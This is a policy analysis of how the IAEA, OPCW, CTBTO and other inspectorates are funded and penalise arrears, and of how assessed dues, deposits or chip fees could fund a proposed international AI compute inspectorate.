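The strongest argument for keeping Article 19 unchanged is that a government under more pressure might quit the UN. The US withdrawal from UNESCO announced in October 2017 gives this argument some support, because the State Department listed mounting arrears among its reasons, along with alleged bias against Israel and the need for reform. A large debt makes membership less attractive, because the member has lost its vote and would have to pay a great deal to get it back, while leaving would at least stop the debt from growing.

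Losing its vote was probably a minor cause of the United States' first withdrawal from UNESCO. The United States announced the withdrawal four years after losing the vote, under a new administration that was hostile to UNESCO for other reasons. Its second withdrawal followed a period when it had its vote.

The UN is also much harder for the United States to give up. Chen expects the country to stay even if it loses its Assembly vote, because it would keep its Security Council seat and veto, though he thinks the loss might encourage Republicans who have long wanted to leave. Losing the Assembly vote is therefore a weak penalty for the United States. Restricting its veto would hurt far more, but that would require a Charter amendment, which the United States could block.

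Fear of an American exit has already cost other members money. Chen writes that they accepted the lower US rates in 2000 partly under intense political pressure and partly because they thought keeping the United States engaged was worth the price. Some resented it. They now get less in return. In 2025 and the first nine months of 2026, the United States paid about 56 per cent of its two regular-budget bills, nearly all of it in 2026. Losing a member that pays half its bill hurts the budget less than losing one that pays in full, so other governments risk less by enforcing the rules against it, although they would still lose its political weight and voluntary contributions if it left.

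Leniency also carries a risk, because other states may copy those that don't pay. Chen says that other members have followed the American example in delaying or withholding money. Over the past decade it has become common for delegations to "disassociate" themselves from parts of the budget after losing a vote on them, as many did over human rights investigations in the 2024 budget. A state can do that and still pay in full. But if more governments begin to deduct the parts they dislike, the UN's income will depend on what members choose to pay, while it will still have to cover the whole budget.

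On balance, interest and an earlier, milder first penalty seem the better options. They would mainly affect governments that can pay and want to stay in good standing, such as the 48 in the Secretary-General's calculation, and a state is unlikely to leave the UN because it has lost the right to chair a committee. The sums would be modest, since the $262 million he hoped to collect in 2019 is about 6 per cent of what the United States alone owed in September 2026.

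## How weapons inspection agencies are funded

Three inspectorates depend on dues much like the UN's, and they are the closest models for an AI inspectorate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies the destruction of chemical weapons and inspects chemical plants. A preparatory commission in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network of sensors that detect nuclear explosions. Each has its own members and budget, so a state that has paid its UN dues in full can still owe money to all three.

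| | IAEA | OPCW | CTBTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular budget for 2026 | €442.1 million | €82.9 million | about $130 million |
| Share spent on verification | just under 40% | 40% | about 80% |
| When a member loses its vote | Arrears reach two years' dues | Arrears reach two years' dues | A bill is unpaid after 365 days |

### The IAEA

The IAEA's *Programa y Presupuesto para 2026-2027* gives an operational budget of €436.1 million, plus €6.0 million for capital investment. The operational budget is 57 per cent of the agency's planned resources, which implies a total of about €765 million. Most of the rest is voluntary funding, much of it to help poorer members use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and industry.

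The IAEA bases its members' contributions on the UN scale, adjusted for its smaller membership. It divides each bill between safeguards (nuclear verification) and everything else. Poorer members pay a reduced rate on the safeguards part, which is called shielding. Shielding dates from the 1970s, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty greatly expanded the agency's inspections and countries with no reactors objected to paying for checks on those that had them. Since 2000, members have been phasing out the discount for better-off developing countries.

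Suppose safeguards cost 100 and the shielded members would pay 10 at their ordinary rates. If they pay half that, the other members have to pay 95 instead of 90, or 5.6 per cent more each. The discount costs the rich members little, but it makes inspections slightly more dependent on them than the rest of the agency's work is. The United States and China owe 45 per cent of the IAEA's budget, according to *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), a commentary in the Australian policy journal Pearls and Irritations. Their share of the UN regular budget is 42 per cent. Shielding and the IAEA's smaller membership probably account for the difference.

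Both countries have increasingly paid late. In a statement on the agency's accounts for 2025, the EU said that members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of that year's regular-budget dues, and called the increase unprecedented. That sum would cover about 15 weeks of operating costs, but the agency's Working Capital Fund has for years held only about €15 million, enough for less than two weeks. In June 2026 Rafael Grossi, the director general, warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received large payments soon.

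The IAEA's penalty resembles Article 19. A member loses its vote under the agency's statute if its arrears equal or exceed its contributions for "the preceding two years", though the General Conference can excuse a member that could not pay. The loss applies throughout the agency, including on the 35-member Board of Governors, which decides whether to report a country for a breach. Article 19 removes a debtor's vote in the General Assembly but not in the Security Council, so a large state would miss the vote it lost at the IAEA more.

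Pearls and Irritations argues that this rule has been enough to deter prolonged default. That may be true, but members can do a great deal of damage before they lose their votes. The United States and China together owe about €200 million a year, so they could run up debts of almost €400 million, or nine tenths of the agency's annual budget, and still vote.

The most serious interruption to IAEA inspections in 2026 was in Iran and was unrelated to dues. Grossi told the General Conference in September that the agency had withdrawn its inspectors from the country and had done no verification on the ground there for over six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant in June, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*. Elsewhere the agency carries out almost 3,000 verification activities a year, and late payment has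 so far threatened this work more than it has visibly stopped it.

### The OPCW

The OPCW (2025) adopted a budget of €82,935,524 for 2026, including €33,240,878 for verification. The 2025 budget was larger, at €87.6 million, but much of the difference was money for security, equipment and investment (OPCW, 2024). Members' dues total €80,016,754 in both years. The Congressional Research Service brief *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* calls this practice "zero nominal growth", meaning that members refuse to let their total dues rise even with inflation.

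The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the OPCW to use the UN scale, adjusted for differences in membership. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan belong to the UN but not to the OPCW, so the UN rates of the OPCW's members add up to only 99.213 per cent. The OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025) closes the gap by multiplying most rates by about 1.0102. It leaves the United States at 22 per cent and the smallest payers at 0.001 per cent, so the countries in between make up the shortfall. China's rate rises from 20.004 to 20.208 per cent. Bangladesh's rate rises slightly above the UN's 0.01 per cent ceiling for the poorest states, which adds about €80 a year to its contribution.

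On this scale the United States owes €17.6 million for 2026, China €16.2 million and Japan €5.6 million, while the smallest payers owe €800 each. The American and Chinese dues total €33.8 million, slightly more than the OPCW spends on verification.

The OPCW ran short of money in both 2025 and 2026. In November 2025 Fernando Arias, then its director-general, told members that late payments had forced it to use all the money in its Working Capital Fund the month before (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference*, 2025). In March 2026 he put the amount used at €3.0 million (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile because the fund's target is €8 million to €9 million, which Arias said covers about five weeks at best. Either the fund was already well below its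 target or the agency had not used all of it.

The OPCW carried out all 200 industry inspections it had planned that year, including 46 between its October council session and the end of December. Large payments at the end of October had arrived just in time.

On 23 November 2026 Sabrina Dallafior, who had succeeded Arias, told members that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that she had told staff by email that the largest contributor had not paid its full contribution for the year. *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, puts the shortfall at about €20 million. That is more than the entire US bill, so other members must owe at least €2.4 million of it.

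Dallafior ordered every branch of the secretariat to pause operational work from 1 December while she reviewed the plans for 2027, unless the missing dues arrived first. The agency had planned 210 industry inspections for 2026, or about 17 a month, so a one-month pause could postpone about that many. Its work to destroy banned munitions in Syria was also at risk.

A shortfall of €20 million nearly halted the OPCW's operations, and the agency's penalty for arrears would not have helped. The Chemical Weapons Convention copies Article 19 of the UN Charter almost word for word, so a member loses its vote when its arrears reach two years of dues, which for the United States is €35.2 million. If the United States had paid everything it owed before 2026 and nothing since, it would be only halfway to that amount, and the unpaid dues would not count as arrears until January. One large payer can therefore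 stop inspections in less than a year, but it would take at least two years to lose its vote.

Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, notes that the State Department had identified two leading nonproliferation agencies as directly advancing US national security before reports emerged of limits on their funding. The decision to withhold money therefore does not seem to reflect a low opinion of their work. An inspectorate's largest contributor can find it useful and still limit its funding as part of a wider dispute with international organisations.

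Many smaller members also pay late. When the OPCW adopted its budget in November 2025, 32 of its 193 members were in arrears, and it told them to pay or propose a payment plan. Money that arrives after the year ends creates an accounting surplus that the agency could not have spent in time, much like the UN's credits. For 2023 this surplus was €3.4 million. Members agreed to let the agency keep the money and spend about half on cybersecurity and building security, and the rest on the 2026 and 2027 budgets and on Syria. They called this exceptional, but it achieves much the same as the UN's credit reform, without a long negotiation over accounting rules.

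Money is also not the main reason the agency inspects less than it used to. It carried out 241 industry inspections a year until the COVID-19 pandemic and plans to return to that number in 2027. The delegation of India (2025) insisted that members regard this as a restoration, not an increase. The frozen budget makes the target harder to meet, and in March Arias cited rising travel costs and worsening security as further reasons why even 210 inspections might not be feasible.

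### The test ban commission

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force because several of the 44 named states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. The signatory states set up a preparatory commission on 19 November 1996 (CTBTO, 2025) and pay for the monitoring network through it. The United States has therefore long helped fund the treaty's verification, even though the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

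The commission's budget is about $130 million a year, which it bills partly in dollars and partly in euros. Since 1997 about four fifths of its spending has gone on verification. The share is higher than at the IAEA or the OPCW because the commission does little else. It has no large aid programme, and its stations, communications links and data centre run all year. Like the OPCW, it uses the UN scale adjusted for its membership, according to the VCDNP (2024), a Vienna research centre.

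According to the same brief, the budget has traditionally risen only with inflation. For 2026 and 2027 the members froze it in cash terms, which the CTBTO (2026) attributed to "the fiscal challenges of our times". If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, the 2027 budget will buy about 4 per cent less than the one for 2025. The EU has expressed concern about the effect on the commission's plans and urged all signatories to pay what they owe.

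The treaty contains a two-year rule like that of Article 19, but it will apply only after the treaty enters into force. Until then, the commission applies a stricter rule. A state that has not paid its full bill within 365 days of receiving it loses its vote until it pays, unless the commission accepts that the state could not pay. This removes most of the time that Article 19 gives states to pay late without penalty, so a government that always pays a year late keeps its vote at the UN but risks losing it at the commission.

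A stricter rule has not made all large members pay promptly. The CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists Japan, Germany and France, but not China, as having paid that year's dues in full by 23 August 2026. China also pays the UN late in the year, and an autumn payment would be well within the 365-day limit. The limit can therefore prevent long debts without doing much to increase the cash an agency has in August.

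The United States has also withheld money from this commission selectively. From 2001 the Bush administration refused to pay its share of the preparations for on-site inspections, but it kept paying for the sensors, which it found useful whether or not the treaty ever entered into force. The preparations were easier to cut because the commission cannot carry out real on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force. If cuts forced a sensor station to switch off for a month, that month's data would be lost permanently, whereas a factory inspection can be done a month late.

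### When the inspected state pays

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that possesses chemical weapons must pay to destroy them. It must also reimburse the OPCW for verifying their storage and destruction, unless the agency's Executive Council decides otherwise. The same applies to factories that once made the weapons. Member states' dues cover routine inspections of ordinary chemical plants, because their owners have done nothing wrong.

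The rule makes the governments that created the cost pay it, so a country that never had chemical weapons doesn't have to help pay for watching Russia or the United States destroy theirs. But the OPCW sends the bill after the inspection, so the inspected state can delay payment. In 2001 the agency had to cut its inspections for lack of cash, partly because states with weapons reimbursed it late. Some states still had unpaid bills of this kind in November 2025, when the OPCW's members urged them to pay immediately.

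The agency expects €247,835 from these payments in 2026, less than 1 per cent of its verification budget, because the last declared stockpiles had been destroyed by July 2023. A charge of this kind is a poor way to fund a permanent agency, since income falls as its work succeeds, but the agency must still pay the staff who would find the next hidden stockpile.

Another weakness is that the state responsible under the convention may be unable to pay, as in Syria. After the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government told the OPCW that it had neither the money nor the expertise to deal with the weapons programme it had inherited. More than 100 locations may have been involved, and by March 2026 inspectors had visited 20 since the change of government.

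The other members decided that voluntary contributions should pay for most of the Syrian work "insofar as sustainable", and added only €438,498 from the 2023 surplus, although they could have covered the cost through their dues. This left the mission dependent on governments that could stop giving without breaking any obligation. In October 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz 2026) warned that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. A month later, the shortage of ordinary dues also threatened the mission.

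An episode in Syria suggests that delaying an inspection can lose evidence. In August 2025 the OPCW learned of 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo that might have been chemical weapons. It postponed the visit because the area was unsafe, and its inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026. Syrian officials told them that the cylinders were no longer there, and later that they had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard. The inspectors found only components that may have come from the cylinders. The delay was for security reasons, but a delay caused by a lack of money would have had the same result.

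### Voluntary money for the Iran deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran required the IAEA to check far more than its ordinary safeguards did, including limits on centrifuges and on stocks of enriched uranium. The agency estimated the extra cost at €9.2 million a year. Its budget for the year was already fixed, so it asked members for donations and later moved some of the cost into its regular budget.

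Funding inspections through donations nearly failed even before the deal took effect. In August 2015 Yukiya Amano, then the agency's head, warned that donations for monitoring an earlier interim agreement would run out within weeks. Governments provided the money because the sum was small and many of them badly wanted the deal to work, and the inspections continued without a break. An agency cannot count on either condition over 10 or 15 years.

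Any donor could have stopped paying at will. A subtler problem with voluntary funding is that the most likely donors are the governments with the strongest interest in what inspectors find. Pearls and Irritations warns that voluntary money can make the agency less neutral and give donors too much influence over its priorities. In Iran's case, using the same procedures for all countries limited that risk, but Iranian officials could still point out who was paying.

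The monitoring ended for reasons other than a loss of donations. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to restrict inspectors' access in 2021, and the bombing of its nuclear sites in June 2025 forced inspectors to leave the country. In June 2026 Grossi told the IAEA's board that the agency was ready to verify a new agreement if negotiators reached one (IAEA, 2026). Members would then have to decide again whether to pay for verification through donations or their dues.

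### Iraqi oil revenue

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles. It also made Iraq liable for the full cost of the inspections. Iraq did not pay, so the UN's special commission relied on donations, borrowed staff and equipment, and later Iraqi assets that other governments had frozen.

The oil-for-food programme gave the inspectors a steadier income. From December 1996 Iraq could sell oil under UN supervision, and buyers paid into an account that the UN controlled. The Council set aside 0.8 per cent of the proceeds for weapons inspection. Iraq sold about $64 billion of oil before the programme ended in 2003, and 0.8 per cent of that is roughly $500 million.

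This money did not need approval from national parliaments, and members' arrears could not reduce it. The Security Council could have ended the arrangement, and Iraq could have cut the income by exporting less, as it did for a month in 2002. But the same exports paid for Iraq's food and medicine, which made a long stoppage hard for its government to sustain.

Inspections still stopped in December 1998, when the inspectors left just before American and British air strikes. Iraq did not let them back until November 2002. Oil revenue kept arriving during those four years, and a new UN commission used it to hire and train staff, study satellite images and prepare for a return, so it could start work within weeks once Iraq agreed. The commission ran on its remaining funds until 2007, when the Council closed it and returned the balance to Iraq.

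This was the most secure funding that any of these inspectors had, and the hardest to copy. It depended on a Security Council that had authorised a war against Iraq and still controlled Iraqi oil sales. No permanent member would accept such terms for itself, and each could veto imposing them on an ally.

### Inspection and enforcement

Inspectors establish what a state has done, other bodies decide what should follow, and governments bear most of the cost. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for breaching its non-proliferation obligations, the first such report in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The board can also reduce or suspend the agency's help and call for the return of materials the agency has supplied. If the board recommends it, the General Conference can suspend a member's privileges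 by a two-thirds majority. Neither body can impose trade sanctions or use force, but the Security Council can do both if no permanent member vetoes it.

In January 2026, OPCW investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one cylinder of toxic gas on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 named people. The investigators cannot prosecute anyone, so they sent their report to the OPCW's Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General. The OPCW's members had already suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. The suspension cost nothing to impose, but it did not make the Assad government reveal the rest of its chemical weapons programme.

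Reporting a breach costs little because it takes some staff time and a board meeting. Sanctions cost more, but hardly any of the expense appears in an international budget. Governments pay for customs checks and investigations, and companies lose trade. When states use force, they pay for it from their defence budgets, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. The IAEA also lost much of its access because of that attack, so its inspectors had less to report to other member states.

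Iraq allows a rough comparison between the costs of inspections and military action, because it faced years of both. Inspectors received about $500 million from Iraq's oil over some six years. The American air patrols over northern and southern Iraq cost around $1 billion a year. After the 2003 invasion, the US Congress provided more than $800 billion for the war and the occupation. One stated purpose of the invasion was to disarm Iraq of weapons that it turned out not to have. UN dues did not pay for the patrols or the invasion, and the General Assembly had no say in whether either took place.

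## Whether assessed dues could pay for AI inspection and enforcement

At least two draft treaties would put AI development under international inspection, and neither has a rule for members that do not pay.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning AI systems whose development takes more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on a chip). The draft has no clause on a budget, members' shares of it or non-payment. Members only promise "good-faith negotiations" on creating an agency to enforce the ban. The treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, so two states could have to set up and fund that agency alone.

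*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The November 2025 draft has one sentence on funding. The budget would come from "assessed contributions of members of the Executive Council", on a scale that the Council sets. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would adopt the budget by consensus.

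All other members would get inspections without paying dues, which might help persuade reluctant states to join. But either payer could stop the money without breaking the agreement, by refusing to agree to a budget. The old budget would not continue in the meantime, and the draft has no clause on arrears. At the UN, a state that wants to withhold funds has to default, because it cannot prevent a two-thirds majority from adopting a budget. The Council can act against a member that violates the agreement, but since it works by consensus, an accused Council member could presumably block that too. Scher and colleagues leave many details to annexes that negotiators would write later, and funding may be one of them.

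### How the UN pays for its AI bodies

The UN has set up two bodies on AI, and neither has dues of its own. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who publish a report each year, and the other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days. Both deal only with non-military AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) asks the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources and mandates", which means without new money. It also invites governments, companies and foundations to publicly make voluntary contributions.

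In February 2026 a journalist asked Secretary-General Guterres how a UN that was running out of money would support its scientific panel on AI. Guterres answered that he was sure there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" and that members would pay their dues (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). In practice the panel borrows its staff from the UN's technology office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO.

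Political support for the panel had weakened by the time the Assembly appointed its 40 members. The Assembly had created the panel by consensus, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. At the same meeting, the Assembly learned that Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to get back under the Article 19 limit, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

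The panel still met its first deadline. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Forty experts reviewing existing research can manage with borrowed staff and donations, but an inspectorate could not, because it would have to keep trained people at data centres all year.

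Donations would also cause more trouble for an inspectorate than for an advisory panel. Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. The Assembly's resolution requires panel members to disclose conflicts of interest, but disclosure would not be enough for inspectors whose findings could shut down a company's main product. This is a good argument for compulsory dues, whatever their faults.

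The UN's other ideas for funding AI work are also voluntary. A UN report on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure discusses a global fund. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes one option, in which large technology platforms would donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of certain transactions. Raising $300 million a year would require $600 billion of transactions at the higher rate or $3 trillion at the lower, and any platform could stop donating at any time.

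### What inspectors would check

The 2025 draft is detailed enough to show what the money would have to buy. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, a unit named after an Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| What inspectors check | Rule in the 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Chip clusters | Members register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days and update the register every 90 days |
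| Chip transfers | Members give 14 days' notice, and the inspectorate has to approve each transfer |
| Chip factories | Inspectors follow each AI chip from fabrication to installation |
| Use of chips | Continuous checks at every declared site, using inspectors, cameras, power readings and reruns of declared work |
| Training runs | From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve in writing; above 10²⁴, a ban |
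| Suspected sites | Up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each member's territory, with access within 24 hours |
| Researchers | Interviews, and auditors inside high-risk organisations |

The upper limit on computing for training is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times that amount for its R1 model. Members could keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to tell permitted use from forbidden training at every large site.

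Most chips are in a few very large data centres, which are easy to find. Scher and colleagues propose that governments monitor all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Smaller ones could take two years, because satellite images and electricity records are of little help in finding clusters of a few hundred chips.

Dues would pay for only part of AI inspection and enforcement. Under the draft, governments would search their own territory for chips, and national intelligence agencies would be relied on to find secret sites. The United States and China would also each run their own verification effort, with full access to the inspectorate's data.

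### What inspections might cost

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) made an early attempt to estimate the cost of AI inspections by comparing them with the IAEA's nuclear inspections.

| Measure | IAEA | AI inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the work | About 2,900 inspections a year | 100 to 1,000 large data centres to inspect |
| Items that inspectors examine in a year | About 165,000 | 58,000 to 580,000 |
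| Output lost to interruptions, as a share of the world economy | 0.002% | 0.006% |

Baker concluded that the direct costs would be lower than the IAEA's or roughly similar, by which he meant less than ten times as high. He called the calculations extremely rough.

The second row rests on a sampling formula. Suppose that N chips exist, that a violation takes M of them, and that inspectors want a probability p of finding at least one. They then have to examine this many chips, chosen at random:

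ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

Baker set the probability of detecting a violation, p, at 90 per cent and the total number of chips, N, at 2.5 billion, deliberately far more than existed. On those assumptions, inspectors would have to examine about 580,000 chips if a violation takes 10,000 chips for a year, or 58,000 if it takes 100,000.

The assumed size of a violation is out of date, because under the 2025 draft 100 H100s could reach the 10²⁴ limit in 117 days. If the world has 10 million AI chips, inspectors have to examine about 2,300 to catch a violation that uses 10,000 of them, but about 230,000 to catch one that uses 100. They would also have to repeat the larger inspection three times a year, because the training run would be over in four months. A stricter limit on training therefore costs much more to enforce, at least by random sampling.

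Baker also assumed that chips would have built-in mechanisms that let inspectors verify how their owners use them. Scher and colleagues think secure versions are probably two to five years away, and want inspectors on site until then. An inspectorate set up now would therefore need more people than Baker's comparison implies.

Baker gives no budget in dollars. The IAEA's verification work costs roughly €170 million a year, so ten times as much would be about €1.7 billion a year. The 2025 draft has no cost estimate for its inspectorate.

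Staffing costs provide another rough check on the $300 million budget. Suppose 500 sites need monitoring and an inspector costs $200,000 a year in pay and travel. Two resident inspectors at each site, the number the US nuclear regulator keeps at each commercial power plant, would cost $200 million a year. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock at each site would take about five people per site and cost $500 million. A budget of $300 million is therefore at the low end of what seems plausible, but it is enough to show how dues would work.

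The companies might bear a larger cost than the inspectorate. Baker puts the cost of interruptions at 0.006 per cent of world output, which is about $7 billion a year in a world economy of roughly $120 trillion. That is an upper bound, because he assumed for this calculation that AI chips produced the world's entire output.

### A $300 million inspectorate

On the UN scale, the United States would owe $66 million of a $300 million budget and China $60 million. Both could easily afford this. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures Fortune published in October. At that rate, they would spend $300 million in less than four hours. At the 2025 price, the inspectorate's whole budget would buy 9,600 H100s, fewer than one of the large data centres it would inspect contains. If a leading AI state did not pay, the reason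 would be political or administrative.

If the inspectorate copied Article 19, the United States and China could together run up arrears of almost $252 million, or 84 per cent of a year's budget, and still vote. Including the current year's dues, they could owe almost $378 million, more than the inspectorate spends in a year.

A reserve that covered the arrears would have to hold $252 million, enough to run the inspectorate for 44 weeks. The working capital of the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectorates lasts only weeks. The reserve would need another $126 million if the United States and China also paid each year's bill at the end of December. To build up $252 million over five years, the inspectorate would have to add 17 per cent to every bill. The two states would owe 42 per cent of that extra money, so the reserve would depend on payments from the same states whose arrears it was meant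 to cover.

Members could instead divide the bill by computing power, which is closer to what the inspectors would inspect. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in its dataset and China about 15 per cent. The dataset covers only a minority of the world's AI clusters and is more than a year old, so these shares are only a guide.

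| | UN scale | Computing power | US and China only |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $66 million | $225 million | $157 million |
| China | $60 million | $45 million | $143 million |
| All other members | $174 million | $30 million | 0 |
| Arrears at which the two would lose their votes | $252 million | $540 million | $600 million |
| The same, as a share of the annual budget | 84% | 180% | 200% |

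The last column is based on the 2025 draft, in which only Council members pay, and on the assumption that they divide the cost in proportion to their UN assessment rates.

Computing power is a fairer basis for dues than the UN scale, because a country without large data centres creates almost no work for the inspectors. It is also riskier, because the United States alone would provide three quarters of the income, and a reserve to cover both countries' arrears would have to be more than twice as large. Governments would have only a small incentive to understate their computing power, since each percentage point of the world total would cost them $3 million a year.

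The UN scale seems the better choice for a new inspectorate. Member states already know their percentages, and those other than the two leading AI states would pay 58 per cent of the bill, enough to keep a reduced service going if neither of the two paid.

### Starving the inspector

A leading AI state could shut down the body that inspects it by not paying its dues. If the United States paid nothing, an inspectorate with a $300 million annual budget and no reserves would run out of money in mid-October, even if every other member paid on 1 January. If China also paid nothing, the money would last until the end of July.

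The chemical weapons inspectorate faced a similar shortage in November 2026. A gap in AI inspections could do more harm, because a forbidden training run can be short. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would reach the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days, and one of 100,000 would reach it in less than three hours. If inspectors returned after a month away, the developer could already have copied the new model to other sites.

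If the United States or China withheld so much money that the inspectorate couldn't do its work, it would also lose the inspectorate's reports on the other. This gives both countries a reason to pay that they don't have at the UN. But both have satellites and spies, and the 2025 draft lets each run its own verification effort, so they would lose less than a smaller country that relied on the inspectorate for all its information.

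Making inspection a condition of using the chips would be more effective, and the 2025 draft partly does this. Under the draft, if the inspectorate cannot verify how a site is using its chips, the owner has to switch them off. A chip factory without adequate monitoring has to stop making AI chips. A government that cut off the inspectorate's money could therefore idle its own companies' data centres, at a cost far above $66 million.

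Each Council member can veto the inspectorate's decisions, so the debtor could veto the shutdown. The rule would be much stronger if a missed inspection automatically closed the site and the Council had to agree to reopen it. Inspectors would still have to check that the chips were off, but that is easier than checking what the chips are computing.

### What a lost vote is worth

An AI inspectorate that copied the UN's division between a council and an assembly would have the same weakness as Article 19. If a small council approved inspections and a large assembly passed the budget, a council member that lost only its assembly vote over unpaid dues could still vote against inspections of its own data centres.

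Under the 2025 draft, ordinary members have no vote on the budget, the training limits or amendments, so they would have no vote to lose for falling into arrears. The United States and China hold all the votes. If one of them lost its vote, the other could appoint the inspectorate's head, approve challenge inspections and amend the agreement on its own.

That threat would probably make the United States or China pay, but neither would sign an agreement that contained it. Either could also leave with 12 months' notice. The draft would then require the departing country to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters, but it is hard to see who could force either of them to do that.

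A larger council would allow milder penalties. If it had 15 member states and most decisions needed a two-thirds majority, a debtor could lose its vote without its rival gaining control.

### Paying is not complying

A government can pay its dues on time and still break the limits. The US share would be $66 million, about the price of 2,100 H100s. That is a small expense for a state hiding a secret project, and such a state would have good reason to pay, since an unpaid bill could draw attention.

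Nuclear inspection has failed in a way that more money would not have prevented. Iraq accepted IAEA inspections in the 1980s and still came close to building a nuclear weapon, partly by working in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. Baker attributes this to the design of the inspection system, which focused on sites governments had declared. After Iraq's program was discovered in 1991, the IAEA began to use powers it had neglected, and dozens of states later agreed to give it wider access.

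Late payment is equally poor evidence of cheating, since a government may withhold money for unrelated reasons, as the United States did from the chemical weapons inspectorate. An AI inspectorate should therefore keep its accounts separate from its findings, and members should not treat a good payment record as evidence of compliance. Dues still matter, because even inspectors with wide powers would find little without a travel budget.

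### The cost of enforcement

Annual dues are poorly suited to enforcement because its costs are hard to predict. The 2025 draft lists trade sanctions, visa bans, cyber operations, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Member states would carry these out themselves and pay for them from their own budgets.

The inspectorate also could not afford some of the less dramatic costs. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might buy chips from owners who can no longer keep them. At the 2025 price, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion, more than the inspectorate's budget for ten years. The draft leaves such purchases to national governments.

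Challenge inspections are cheaper but irregular. If each one cost $100,000 and 50 countries each received the draft's maximum of 20, the total would be $100 million, a third of the annual budget. In a year with few challenges, the inspectorate might spend almost nothing on them. A contingency fund could absorb this variation, because the limit per country also limits the cost.

Members could bill for larger operations separately, as the UN does for peacekeeping missions. The money would then match the need, but each government could refuse to pay for operations it disliked, as the Soviet Union and France did over the Congo. A state would be even less likely to pay for an operation against itself or an ally. The objection therefore holds for enforcement, but not for routine inspection, which needs about the same staff and equipment every year.

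### Safer ways to raise the money

An inspectorate could avoid one of the UN's worst problems at no cost by adopting the UN's new rule on credits from the start. Its rules should also keep last year's budget in force until members agree on a new one. In the 2025 draft, this would prevent any payer from blocking funding by refusing consent.

Prepayment would give more protection against missed dues. Each member could deposit two years' dues when it joined: $132 million for the United States, $120 million for China and $600 million in all. If a member stopped paying, its deposit would cover the missed dues until its arrears reached two years' worth, the level at which it would lose its vote under a copy of Article 19. Other members' money would not be needed before then. Legislatures would vote on the deposit when they ratified the agreement, which is likely to be when support for inspections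 is highest.

A deposit cannot make a state pay in the third year, but it would give other members two years to negotiate or find replacement money, compared with the few weeks the chemical weapons inspectorate had in 2026. An ordinary reserve of $252 million would be cheaper, but the other members would put up most of the money to cover two states' debts.

The inspectorate could also charge the facilities it inspects. With 10 million H100-equivalents at declared sites, an annual fee of $30 for each would raise $300 million a year. The $30 fee is about 0.1 per cent of the price of an H100, too little to make anyone hide chips. Unlike the charges for verifying the destruction of chemical weapons, this fee would bring in money for as long as companies used the chips.

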